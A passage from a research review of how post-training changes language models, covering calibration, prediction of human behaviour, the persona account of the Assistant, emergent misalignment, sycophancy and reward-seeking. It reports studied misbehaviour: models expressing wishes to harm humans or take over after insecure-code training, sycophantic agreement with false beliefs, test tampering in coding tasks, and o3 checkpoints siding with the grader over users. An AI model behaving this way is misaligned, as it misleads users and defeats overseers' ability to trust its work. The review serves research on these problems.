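$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose RLHF would express one of two views 95% of the time and the target is an even split. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that view's share falls to 81%. The relative probabilities of replies that express the same view do not change, so the model can still favour the better-written ones. The researchers have tried a practical version in only two settings, where it moved the shares closer to the target.

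### Predicting what people do

A model that has learned which replies people like may become worse at predicting how people behave. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this by comparing 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its chat version, on 10,050 decisions by real people.

The decisions came from games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decided twenty times whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, even of bad products. The other games were price negotiations and two classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, played ten times. Each model received the rules and the history so far. The researchers took the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept"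 and "reject" and correlated them with what the person did. A model won a comparison if its correlation was higher than that of the other model in its pair.

| Comparisons won | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

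The base models won 213 to 22 in the multi-round games. The chat models won when people played a game only once or chose between two lotteries. The result also reversed between rounds of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games. In bargaining, for example, the chat models won the first round 61 to 32 but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

The researchers explain this with the social-science distinction between normative accounts of how people should act and descriptive accounts of how they do act. Preference training rewards replies that people approve of, so a chat model may expect others to be fair and cooperative. But someone whose opponent has just cheated them may retaliate, and earlier rounds give players many such reasons to depart from the norm. Players in a single game with no history have fewer reasons to do so, and the norm predicts their behaviour better. The chat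 models' success in single games also makes it unlikely that post-training simply damaged their general ability.

One difficulty is that the explanation combines two norms, textbook answers and behaviour that people approve of. In the one-shot games, the chat models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, at which neither player could gain by changing their choice alone. The average correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for the base models. But the equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma is for both players to betray each other, which people generally don't approve of. The one-shot results are therefore stronger evidence that chat models predict textbook answers than that they predict approved behaviour. One-shot games are also common in textbooks, so chat models may just be better at recalling the standard analysis.

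Counts of wins do not show the margins, which varied. Among the largest models, the base version's median lead in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated classic games. The 235 comparisons are also not independent, because many of the models are closely related. People played against language models, usually without knowing it, so their choices may not represent how people treat each other.

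Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of experimental sessions with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In almost every comparison, base models assigned higher probability to people's responses than their post-trained versions did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. The effect grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people.

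After post-training, the models' top choice matched people's less often. Greater certainty alone would not have changed how often they matched, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Giving the model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to its predictions for that person.

Binz and colleagues found a loss in every area of psychology they examined, which seems to conflict with the chat models' success in one-shot games and lotteries. One possible explanation is that the studies use different measures, since scoring by probability penalises an overconfident model more than scoring by correlation does. Another is that Psych-201 transcripts include the participant's earlier responses, which makes them more like the later rounds of a game. Neither study tests these explanations.

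Further training does not by itself cause the loss. On tasks it had not seen, Centaur, a language model trained on an earlier collection of human experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. Unlike a chat model's training, Centaur's rewards matching what people did.

### Confidence before and after tuning

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early and much-cited example of calibration getting worse after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the post-trained model's probabilities matched less well. GPT-4 is now an old model, and recent studies have examined more models and more ways of measuring confidence.

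In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on exam-style questions. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by the model's confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in half its answers but right on only 70% of them, and has no gap on the rest, its calibration error is 10 points. The average error rose from about 6 points for the base models to 22 for the chat models, even though accuracy improved by nearly 5 points. The increase in error ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma.

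The chat models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in the Assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore reduced overconfidence without any training.

Multiple-choice tests cover only single-letter answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested open questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 replies name Paris, confidence is 70%. Base models that answered directly, even very small ones, were well calibrated on this measure without being trained for it. Many chat models were overconfident.

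The researchers explain the base models' success through the next-token loss. Suppose that there are two possible answers, and a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 = 0.70$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.67. Pre-training should make such an easy improvement if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. When a base model reasons step by step through a maths problem, it can't predict this, and its calibration does get worse.

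Training for reward has no such correction. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model whose favourite answer is right 60% of the time earns most by always giving that answer. Its replies then agree 100% of the time but are right only 60% of the time. In this case, diversity collapse and overconfidence are the same change measured in two ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that scoring rules that give nothing for "I don't know" add to the problem, because a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

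By this reasoning, SFT should harm calibration less than preference training does, since it keeps the next-token loss. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in one family of models, where the SFT version stayed fairly well calibrated and the DPO version did not. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT alone can harm calibration. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced the harm with little loss of accuracy. Both findings can hold if SFT keeps a model calibrated on text like its training examples but not on other questions.

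Studies usually find that tuning harms calibration, but *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower calibration error than their base versions at every size tested, on all three measures of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a large increase in error for two models from the same family. The two studies' questions and prompts may explain the difference, but until someone compares them directly, it is unsafe to assume that tuning always harms calibration.

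### Prompt format, temperature and closed models

Two of the studies checked whether the prompt format, rather than the tuning, could explain their results. In the multi-round games, the base models still outperformed the tuned models by about five to one, whether both received plain text or both received the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute 13 of the 16 points of added calibration error to the tuning and 3 to the template. Format matters most for whether a base model can do the task at all. When Eilam Shapira and colleagues removed the structured ending from their prompts, the base models' combined probability for the decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

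Temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, also affects measured variety. A temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At 0.6, a token that was five times as likely as another becomes about fifteen times as likely. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every Olmo checkpoint, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same setting throughout makes the comparison fair, but 0.6 probably reduced the base model's variety, so the drop from 3.4 effective answers may be an underestimate.

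The companies with the leading closed models do not release the base versions, so outsiders can measure a closed chat model but not what post-training changed. This is the hardest limit to overcome. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), for example, reports a calibration error of 21.2% for GPT-4o, which fell to 7.0% when a small open base model was used as a reference. The error shows that GPT-4o was overconfident or underconfident on those questions, but not that post-training caused this. Dierking and colleagues could train GPT-4.1 mini further, but it had already been through OpenAI's post-training.

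In open models, the gaps in variety and in predicting people tend to grow with size, and the gap in likeness to people has also grown in newer Qwen generations. If these trends continued, the leading models would show larger losses than the ones tested. But their developers may use broader data or train for calibration directly, and only comparisons with the unreleased base models could show whether the losses are larger.

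## Evidence from inside the model about the assistant character

A chat model usually replies in the first person, as an AI assistant. Comparing its outputs with a base model's shows how the replies changed, but not who or what the "I" refers to. Researchers have proposed several answers and tested some by measuring and altering a model's internal states as it writes.

### Characters and the models that write them

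In 2022 a writer known as janus argued in an essay called *Simulators* that a model like GPT-3 simulates characters. The Astral Codex Ten article *janus simulators* illustrates this with the question of whether the model likes you. The model predicts what the character it is playing would say, so a friendly assistant says yes and Darth Vader threatens to destroy you, and neither answer is evidence of what the model itself likes. In a related 2023 article in *Nature*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds recommended role play and simulation as ways to understand what language models do.

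Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog in February 2026, developed this idea into the persona selection model. A base model has to model the people in a story or forum thread to predict the text well, so pre-training teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one might discuss Hamlet's, but are more wary of attributing beliefs to the model that writes the character. In their shorter summary, they say that users are talking "not to the AI itself but to a character".

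*Fictionalism about Personas* describes three philosophical views of how a model relates to its persona. Realists hold that the model really has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The article defends fictionalism, arguing in part that realism can't explain how training would produce such mental states. Experiments on a model's internal states can test whether the Assistant resembles the model's other characters, but they are unlikely to settle this dispute.

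### A mask or a simulation engine

The persona account could be correct but incomplete, because training might also give the model goals that don't belong to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures. In one, the model is a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, and the Assistant is its mask. The creature plays the Assistant only to serve its own goals, so it could stop. In the other, the model is a neutral simulation engine, like the laws of physics, and the Assistant is a person in the simulated world. The engine does not use the Assistant for ends of its own.

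They also describe an intermediate case, in which the model has a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. If developers trained a model to maximise engagement, it might learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas wanted to.

Some evidence counts against the shoggoth view, in which the model has strong goals of its own behind the assistant character. Such a model would probably show some sign of those goals outside conversations, but Marks and colleagues seldom see any. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the line as part of a programming notebook's metadata, much as a base model might.

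They found some exceptions. Given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. In another test, the model continued a message written in the user's voice, in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. One was a task the model tends to prefer, a probability problem about dice, and the other was one it tends to avoid, planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with the preferred outcome 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant was not writing. The model might have acquired those preferences itself, the Assistant's traits might have leaked into other characters, or the model might have learned to write stories that go the Assistant's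 way. The result fits all three explanations, but it shows that the chat model no longer simply predicts its original corpus.

### What the chat model inherits

If post-training mainly selects a character, most of the base model's concepts should remain afterwards. Researchers have tested this by training sparse autoencoders on a base model's internal states, and these usually work well on its chat version too. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that less than 1% of features were unique to the chat version. Such features often concern refusals, false information, the model's emotions or the chat template.

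Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards inherited features. A few new features could also matter a lot, since refusing requests is a large part of what distinguishes the Assistant from other characters.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined when character traits first appear. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal states that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. In OLMo 3, these vectors were present within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could still be used to control the finished chat model. Post-training, especially DPO, made the traits less visible but did not erase the vectors.

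*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers detected emotion in base models' internal states as accurately as in those of chat models. The study presents this as support for persona selection. The result is good evidence that the emotion representations come from pre-training, but weaker evidence that the Assistant's own emotional language depends on them. A model can represent information without using it in its answers, as Laubrock found with AI-written text.

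### Finding the Assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant's place among other characters in three open chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They averaged the model's internal states over its replies to get a vector for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

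The leading direction was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and analysts, evaluators and consultants at the other. The researchers then added the model's ordinary replies as the Assistant, which the analysis had not included. These replies fell near the extreme of the consultants' side. On the other main directions, the Assistant was somewhere in the middle.

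The Assistant Axis is the Assistant's average internal state minus the average over fully played roles. The leading direction may match this axis partly because of how the data were chosen. Some role vectors came from replies in which the model still called itself an AI, so the replies already differed in how much of the Assistant remained.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction to its internal state as it writes. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, normally named its developer, Alibaba, when asked where it came from. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. When playing a debugger, it became "Alex Carter", with over a decade of experience, and under stronger steering this character prayed "to the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also became mystical and theatrical when steered far enough.

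Lu and colleagues also used the axis from chat models to steer two base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and people with a religious purpose less often. This is some of the best evidence that the Assistant draws on human characters from the corpus, since nobody had trained these base models to be assistants. The researchers also found nearly the same main directions in Gemma's base model as in the chat version, but that is weaker evidence because they measured the base model's internal states on replies that the chat version had written.

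### When models leave the Assistant behind

Lu and colleagues tested whether chat models stay in character by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The chat models stayed close to the Assistant character while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI consciousness.

The researchers call this persona drift, but the word suggests more momentum than they found, because each reply's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one.

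The further a reply was from the Assistant character, the more often a harmful reply followed, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The type of character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues then tested a way to keep the model in character, called activation capping. At selected layers, it changes the internal state $h$ by

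$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed on it. If $\tau$ is 5 and the current position is 2, the formula adds 3 units in the Assistant's direction. If the position is 6, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful role, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

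In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of mind, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the model was more measured and stopped encouraging the belief. This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, because the researchers changed only the model's internal state. But it comes from a few conversations with simulated users, and real people might have responded differently to the new replies.

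### The chat template as a switch

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested whether the way a chat model talks about itself depends on the chat template. The study compared eight pairs of base and chat models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model replied ten times to each of ten prompts that invited it to talk about itself, and another language model labelled the replies.

| Share of replies | Base model, no template | Chat model, no template | Chat model, with template |
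|---|---|---|---|
| Deny or limit the model's experience or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim experience, as in "I feel" | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The last two columns come from the same models with the same parameters. Gemma 2 9B was asked what it feels like to be itself. With the template, it answered that it had no feelings. Without the template, it described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me". This difference fits the persona account if the template acts as a cue to play the Assistant. It also means neither kind of answer is reliable evidence about what the model is like.

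Maczan then looked for the switch inside three of the models by taking the average difference between their internal states when they did and did not disclaim. Adding this direction without the template raised the disclaimer rate to the level seen with the template or higher. In Gemma, for example, it rose from 52% to 75%, the same rate as with the template.

As a control, Maczan added random directions of the same size, which made little difference in Llama and Gemma. But in Qwen, a random direction cut disclaimers by 25 points, while subtracting the disclaimer direction cut them by only 10, so the evidence that the disclaimer direction controls disclaimers is weaker for Qwen.

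The template may also explain part of an earlier result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked a small Qwen3 model open questions, such as what fascinated it. Words like "consciousness" and "existence" each appeared in 25–34% of the chat version's replies but in under about 9% of the base version's. Post-training seems to have made the model more introspective, but only the chat version received the template. Separating the effects of post-training and the template would require testing the chat version without the template, as Maczan did. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say only that their result is consistent with post-training amplifying vocabulary the model already had.

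They also found that a feature's label can be misleading. One Qwen feature was most active when the model's output described it as only an AI, so they labelled the feature "AI self-disclaimer". Amplifying it, however, reduced the rate of disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% and produced musings about contemplation, which were often repetitive. A name like "Assistant" or "toxic persona" is therefore only a hypothesis about what a direction does, and researchers need to test it at more than one strength.

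### What insecure code implies about a character

The persona account can also be used to predict what a model learns from narrow training. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for. The model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would write such code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant could be any of three characters, and that the model updates their probabilities by Bayes' theorem after each flawed example:

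| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing the flaw | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 90% | 0.1% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 9.9% | 5% | 73% | 23% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 90% | 13% | 77% |

Carelessness is the more likely explanation for one flaw, but malice becomes more likely after a second, because a malicious programmer adds flaws much more reliably. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might write it 90% of the time, so the flaws would not change the probability of each character. Developers apply this idea in inoculation prompting, where they change the training prompts to request the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code with such a request did not become broadly misaligned.

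Measurements inside models fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o after similar training and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the misalignment. In pre-training text, the same feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training in four open models amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features for the assistant identity. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers removed a set of persona directions, and the misalignment did not re-emerge in a second pass through the training data.

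However, the persona account could have explained the opposite result almost as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless. If careless programmers in the table also wrote the flaw 90% of the time, training on insecure code would not make malice more likely relative to carelessness, and the account would predict a careless model. A clearer case is a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Old bird names are much stronger evidence of a nineteenth-century speaker than insecure code is of a malicious one.

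Two papers offer alternatives to the persona account. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) proposes an explanation based on similarities in how the model represents different data, which need not involve a character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than simply moving it to a worse one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character should be. An incoherent character would therefore be hard to count as evidence for or against that account.

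Some of the effect may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the model.

The evidence from inoculation is mixed too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the added prompt works only if it mentions the unwanted behaviour, so its meaning matters. But in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tried to confine bad behaviour to prompts that contained an invented marker, and prompts that negated the marker often brought out the behaviour too, though this varied between training runs. The model seems to have associated the behaviour with particular words more than it learned when the Assistant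 has permission to misbehave.

### Why a chatbot talks about its ancestors

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order itself, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues think this happens because the Assistant is built from personas that are mostly human, so the model sometimes writes it as if it were literally a person.

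A model's promise to turn up in a blazer is better evidence that it represents a speaker than its use of the phrase "our ancestors". Almost everything written about human evolution has a human author, so "our ancestors" is the usual phrase, and a model could use it without representing a speaker at all. The promise makes more sense if the model was representing a scene with a shopkeeper in it.

Developers could also have encouraged human-sounding language by rewarding it. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward its expressions of emotion, and they note that Gemini's panic while playing Pokémon seems to accompany worse decisions. Still, a mannerism can become more common without direct reward if it tends to occur in replies that score well.

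The Assistant also draws on fictional AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with making paperclips, a stock goal for a rogue AI. This suggests that the idea came from fiction about AI. It doesn't show that the Assistant had such a goal beforehand, because the opening line already said it had a secret goal.

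Marks and colleagues worry that training an assistant to deny emotions might lead the model to infer that the Assistant has them and is lying. Maczan found little sign of this in small models. When steering suppressed the disclaimers, claims of feeling mostly did not increase.

### What would count against the persona account

Behaviour that no plausible character would show might be evidence against the theory that the model is playing a character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if every strange answer counts as bad acting, no behaviour could refute the theory. A goal that stayed the same whichever character the model played would be stronger evidence against the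 theory, especially if the goal depended on features absent from the base model.

The post *role playing vs self modelling* objects to treating the Assistant as just one role among many. A model that believed it was John F. Kennedy couldn't phone his wife or walk anywhere, and it would know far more programming languages than he could have. A model that plays the Assistant meets the users, files and code it expects. Training that involves acting and seeing the results should therefore favour the Assistant as a more accurate description of the system, even though developers can choose many of its other traits. The post predicts that a model told it was Kennedy and then trained extensively on coding tasks would stop believing it, but reports no such experiment.

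More reinforcement learning may be the hardest test of the persona account. Networks that started from random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go with no human examples, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a persona. Marks and colleagues expect chat models to reuse personas because that is an easy way to learn to write helpful replies, but they acknowledge that much more post-training could produce other kinds of goals. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the account predicted behaviour no less well that year.

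*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that some companies already use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and that reinforcement learning can erode alignment. Its experiments support the persona account, since post-training could select a persona but not instil values that pre-training had left out. But the models in these experiments were small compared with the leading ones. Lu and colleagues tested models without reasoning training, or with reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether the Assistant Axis would look the same after the long reinforcement learning that current models go through.

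## Experiments that train models to be agreeable or warm

The covariance theorem predicts when preference training will make a model agree more with its user's false beliefs. Researchers have since measured agreement at each stage of training and trained models to be warmer to see what else changes.

### Where sycophancy enters

Two early studies pointed to different causes of sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in widely used chatbots and traced it to preference data, because human raters and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic replies.

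Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the early studies measured different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They then measured how far the sentence moved the model:

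$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}$$

Here $a$ is the model's own answer, $x$ is the suggested one, $p_0$ is the probability without the suggestion and $p(\cdot \mid s)$ is the probability with it. The first term is the model's initial lead, and the model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least that large. For example, a base model might give its own answer a probability of 0.5 and the suggested one 0.25, a lead of 0.69, while its chat version gives them 0.95 and 0.01, a lead of 4.55. The same push of 2 would change the base model's answer but not the chat model's.

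Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, so the chat models often changed their answers less than their base models did, even though they gave the user's claim no less weight. The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In ten such comparisons, repeated across models and datasets, the base and released versions agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation, so part of this effect is not deference.

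The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, but released chat models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user said "I think the answer is X", the post-trained models switched on 61–100% of questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Models therefore seem to learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pre-training, as Perez and colleagues' results suggested, and to give way to objections after they have answered during post-training.

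Preference training may not be the stage most responsible for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on every training stage of three open models. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a test of social sycophancy, which covers validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice and accepting the user's premise, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to roughly 75–84% after SFT. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions after pre-training came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is not supposed to reward agreement.

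This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause, however. Much of the SFT data came from larger chat models that had themselves been through preference training, so the examples may already have reflected those preferences. In all three families' preference data, the chosen replies also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

One result from Yang and colleagues seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' findings. When challenged with increasingly forceful rebuttals, base models abandoned correct answers more often than the SFT versions did. But these rebuttals included reasons and citations, and an AI judge had to interpret the base models' free-form text. Base models may be more easily swayed by arguments than by a bare objection.

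### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of training models for a pleasant manner. They took 1,617 ShareGPT conversations, containing 3,667 chatbot replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions. GPT-4o was to write like "someone's closest and most supportive friend", validate the user's feelings and use "we", but leave every fact unchanged.

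The researchers used SFT on these replies to train five existing chat models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by how much higher the probability a small language model gave the text was after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models' replies warmer.

The warm models then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase, adjusted for model and task, was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

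The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm model sympathised and said they were right.

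Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations:

- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
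- **Fine-tuning as such.** Three of the models received the same training with replies rewritten to be cold, meaning concise, direct and unemotional. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- **The method.** Asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar effects, but they were smaller and less consistent.

The cold models are a useful control, but they aren't neutral, because a direct style could itself improve accuracy and hide any harm from the fine-tuning. A neutral control would be a model fine-tuned on the same conversations without any rewriting.

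### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran that control. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families) on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. The table gives the average change across the three models on tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

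| Change in accuracy, in points | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

On average, training on ordinary ChatGPT conversations did about as much harm as training on warm ones, but the warm Llama and Qwen models each lost about 4 points more on general knowledge than the neutral ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly from the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

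The two studies are less contradictory than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used small models and almost ten times as many conversations, so fine-tuning itself could do more harm. In Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models, cold training on the same conversations did little or no harm. Shi and colleagues also did not test their neutral control on sad users with false beliefs, for whom the warm models had done worst. The control therefore casts doubt on how much of the average loss warmth caused, but not on whether warmth caused the extra errors in those conversations.

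A smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests provides better evidence that warmth need not reduce accuracy. After training on warm answers to these examples, Llama's scores on all three tests in the table were unchanged, and the other two models' scores changed by at most 3 points. But Llama's empathy score on counselling questions rose by only 0.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.81 after the warm ShareGPT training, so it may have stayed accurate partly because it became only slightly warmer. The warm versions of all three models also scored 9 to 23 points lower on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. A model can therefore keep its factual knowledge but become less likely to state it under pressure.

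Emotional messages improved honesty in all six versions of Llama and DeepSeek that Shi and colleagues tested, but they cut the original Llama's score on medical reasoning from 43% to 29%. The score fell partly because the model sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering their questions.

### Serving the user or the grader

Sycophancy tests compare a user's beliefs with the truth, but they can't show whether a model agrees to please the user or because it has learned that agreement earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates these motives by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its output in training.

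One experiment used two copies of a model, each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate behaviour they have read about. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write code in different styles, each matching its grader's preference. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 29 percentage points in the grader's favour. For a version that had learned to pass coding tasks by tampering with the tests, it was 83 points.

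The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

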